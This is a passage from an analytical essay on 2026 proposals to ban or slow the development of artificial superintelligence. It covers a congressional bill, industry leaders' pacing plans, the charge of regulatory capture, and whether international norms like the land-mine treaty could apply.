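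Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further on 23 September 2026, when they unveiled *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. According to their summary, the bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. A company that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", and a person could spend up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone had built.

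The summary's broad definition of superintelligence covers any system whose abilities "match or exceed" human ones across a wide range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. That is close to most definitions of AGI, so a company that believed it had reached AGI would have to worry that its current products were illegal. The broad definition makes evasion harder, but it may lose the support of people who want to ban only machines far beyond human ability.

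Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, but that its supporters included employees of leading AI companies. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly, and objected to "playing such games" with it. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, thought catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Their support matters because employees are almost the only source of professional disapproval these companies face, but a few employees can't stop the work by refusing to do it.

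### Slowing down without giving up the goal

Most of the prominent proposals from inside the industry would slow AI development but keep the goal of building artificial general intelligence. In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the American government to help create tools for slowing AI down if that became necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Someone eager to build superintelligence could sign such a letter.

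The chief executives followed in September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of Amodei calling for one. On 30 November, Amodei and OpenAI's leaders each published more detailed proposals.

Amodei considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and outside evaluators inside each company. He also proposes limits on how fast AI can be used to improve AI, and broader legal control over the pace of the most advanced work. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that he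 would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and would let the government block training or releases.

The waiting period would matter most if AI made research much faster. Suppose a company has to wait 75 days between generations of models. If developing each generation takes 90 days, the wait cuts the number of generations from about four a year to about two. If AI later shortens development to ten days, the wait cuts the number from about 36 a year to about four. The wait would not limit how much better each generation could be.

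Altman and Greg Brockman would instead limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they give their belief in human control as a reason both for these limits and for continuing to build AI. They write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than lose control by building it. Constantin reports that the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and that a laboratory would have to show it had enough safeguards before crossing each threshold.

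OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. Perplexity is easy to calculate and hard to dispute once everyone uses the same text, but it is an odd way to compare machines with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models already predicted the next piece of text better than people did. A company can also make a model much more capable without improving its perplexity, by giving it tools, further training or more time to reason. Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

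| Proposal | What would happen to the goal | Who would decide when to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Prohibited until two conditions are met | Scientists, by broad consensus, and the public |
| Employee letter, July 2026 | Still allowed, with tools for slowing down | Not settled |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, September 2026 | Prohibited permanently | Congress, by changing the law |
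| Amodei's proposals, November 2026 | Still allowed, at a slower pace | A government able to block training or releases |
| Altman and Brockman's proposals, November 2026 | Still allowed, up to limits that can rise | Not settled |

The Statement and OpenAI's proposals both set conditions for going ahead, so banning the goal and pacing it are more alike than they sound in slogans. The main difference is that during a serious scientific dispute about safety, the Statement would keep superintelligence illegal, while OpenAI's plan would let laboratories continue up to the next threshold.

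Pacing could also make the goal more respectable. When Britain licensed IVF clinics, it confirmed that IVF was proper medicine, and a company with a government permit to train its next model could similarly claim that its work was legitimate. But a permit law would also give officials the inspectors and legal powers needed to enforce a ban. Someone who wants a ban might therefore reasonably support pacing as a first step, or oppose it because it could make a ban less likely.

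### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, criticized Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to benefit themselves. As VandeHei and Allen report, he argued that large laboratories could absorb the rules' fixed costs, but the many small companies adapting models for business customers could not. If audits and evaluators cost $30 million a year, a company with $30 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on compliance, while a startup with $60 million would spend half.

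Advocates of regulation reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. That danger is a reason a government might want to cover small companies, but it doesn't reduce their costs. A better answer would be to regulate only the most advanced developers. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the plan as covering frontier companies. If that is right, most of the businesses Sacks worries about would be exempt, but the law would not deal with the small dangerous models.

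In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's role. He agrees that a commercial race makes harm more likely, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A slowdown that preserves everyone's position benefits the leader. That gives legislators a reason to write the rules themselves, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's proposals are bad, since a measure can serve both the public and the company that proposed it.

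The charge applies less obviously to a ban, because the leading companies would lose the most valuable thing they hope to build. They might still benefit, since the companies with the best existing models would face fewer challengers if nobody could legally train a better one.

### Whether profit and rivalry make reversal impossible

Many people think it is too late to stigmatize the goal. They argue that superintelligence could bring so much money and power that some company or country will always pursue it, and that anyone who abstains only gives the others a lead.

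History doesn't support the strongest version of this claim. Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807, when the trade was very profitable and the country was at war with France. It then used its navy and treaties to press other countries to do the same. But the campaign took decades, and Britain, which enforced the result, had the most powerful navy in the world.

Land mines and cluster munitions show that a norm can also spread without the strongest states. The United States, Russia and China opposed the 1997 and 2008 treaties that banned these weapons. Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, studied the treaties and argues that such norms can take off partly because great powers oppose them. On her account, smaller states joined early because they wanted to lead, and campaigners praised them for it, before the usual pressure to copy other states or avoid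 public shaming had much effect.

A similar process could begin with superintelligence. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. Such a pact would give Britain a chance to lead. VandeHei and Allen report that Hassabis endorsed the idea the same day. But a company can accept that principle and keep pursuing superintelligence, as long as it says it will remain in control of the technology. The mine treaty banned a specific weapon, so governments could not join it and continue laying mines, even if they promised to do so responsibly.

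Petrova's finding shows that a norm can spread without great powers, but not that it can achieve its purpose without them. Every state that gives up land mines saves some lives, whatever the others do. But a hundred countries with no advanced laboratory could ban superintelligence without reducing the danger much, because one developer elsewhere could still build it. Military rivalry has also weakened the mine norm. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland moved to leave the treaty because of the threat from Russia.

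The stigma against anti-personnel mines may still have influenced countries that refused to join the mine treaty. The United States never joined but hardly used the weapons after 1991, although it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. A norm against superintelligence could similarly make a government that rejected it more cautious, or make it harder for that country's companies to recruit abroad.

### Whose refusal would defeat the norm

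Finnemore and Sikkink count some states as critical because of their moral standing, but the critical actors for superintelligence are those that could build it or stop others from building it.

Any one of the leading laboratories could defeat a voluntary norm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would each have to hold back, and each would have to believe that Meta and Elon Musk's xAI would too. This is why Amodei wants a law. One company's refusal would then matter much less, because that company could not legally continue. Companies such as IBM and SoftBank are not critical, whatever they say about the goal.

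The American government is therefore the most important actor, and it has shown little interest in such a norm. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". Basu summarizes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The one-page accord includes outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but no penalties. That day Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. If officials use the term for ordinary software, it will be harder to persuade the public that nobody should build superintelligence.

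Politicians seem to be losing patience with the people who run AI companies. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that lawmakers regard them as an enormous political liability. This could be the beginning of a stigma, but at least some of the hostility is towards warnings about AI, and politicians who want executives to stop frightening voters do not necessarily want them to stop their research. Basu calls Amodei both a "MAGA bogeyman" and the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down.

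China is the other critical state. If American laboratories stopped and Chinese ones did not, China would eventually take the lead, and fear of that makes it harder for American politicians to support a ban. The two governments have begun to cooperate on a smaller scale. Amodei says the White House has agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is much easier to accept than inspections of each other's data centres, which a ban would probably require.

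The Netherlands and Taiwan have more influence than their size suggests because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. With both governments' cooperation, it would be much easier to limit computing power in countries that rejected the norm. But both depend on American support for their security and would be unlikely to act against the United States.

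Even a successful stigma might change only what companies say. Anthropic already prefers the phrase "powerful AI", and its competitors could stop mentioning superintelligence without changing their research. Outsiders would then know less about what the companies were trying to build. To avoid this, campaigners would have to stigmatize something inspectors could check, such as training models with more than a certain amount of computing power or letting AI systems develop their successors without human approval.
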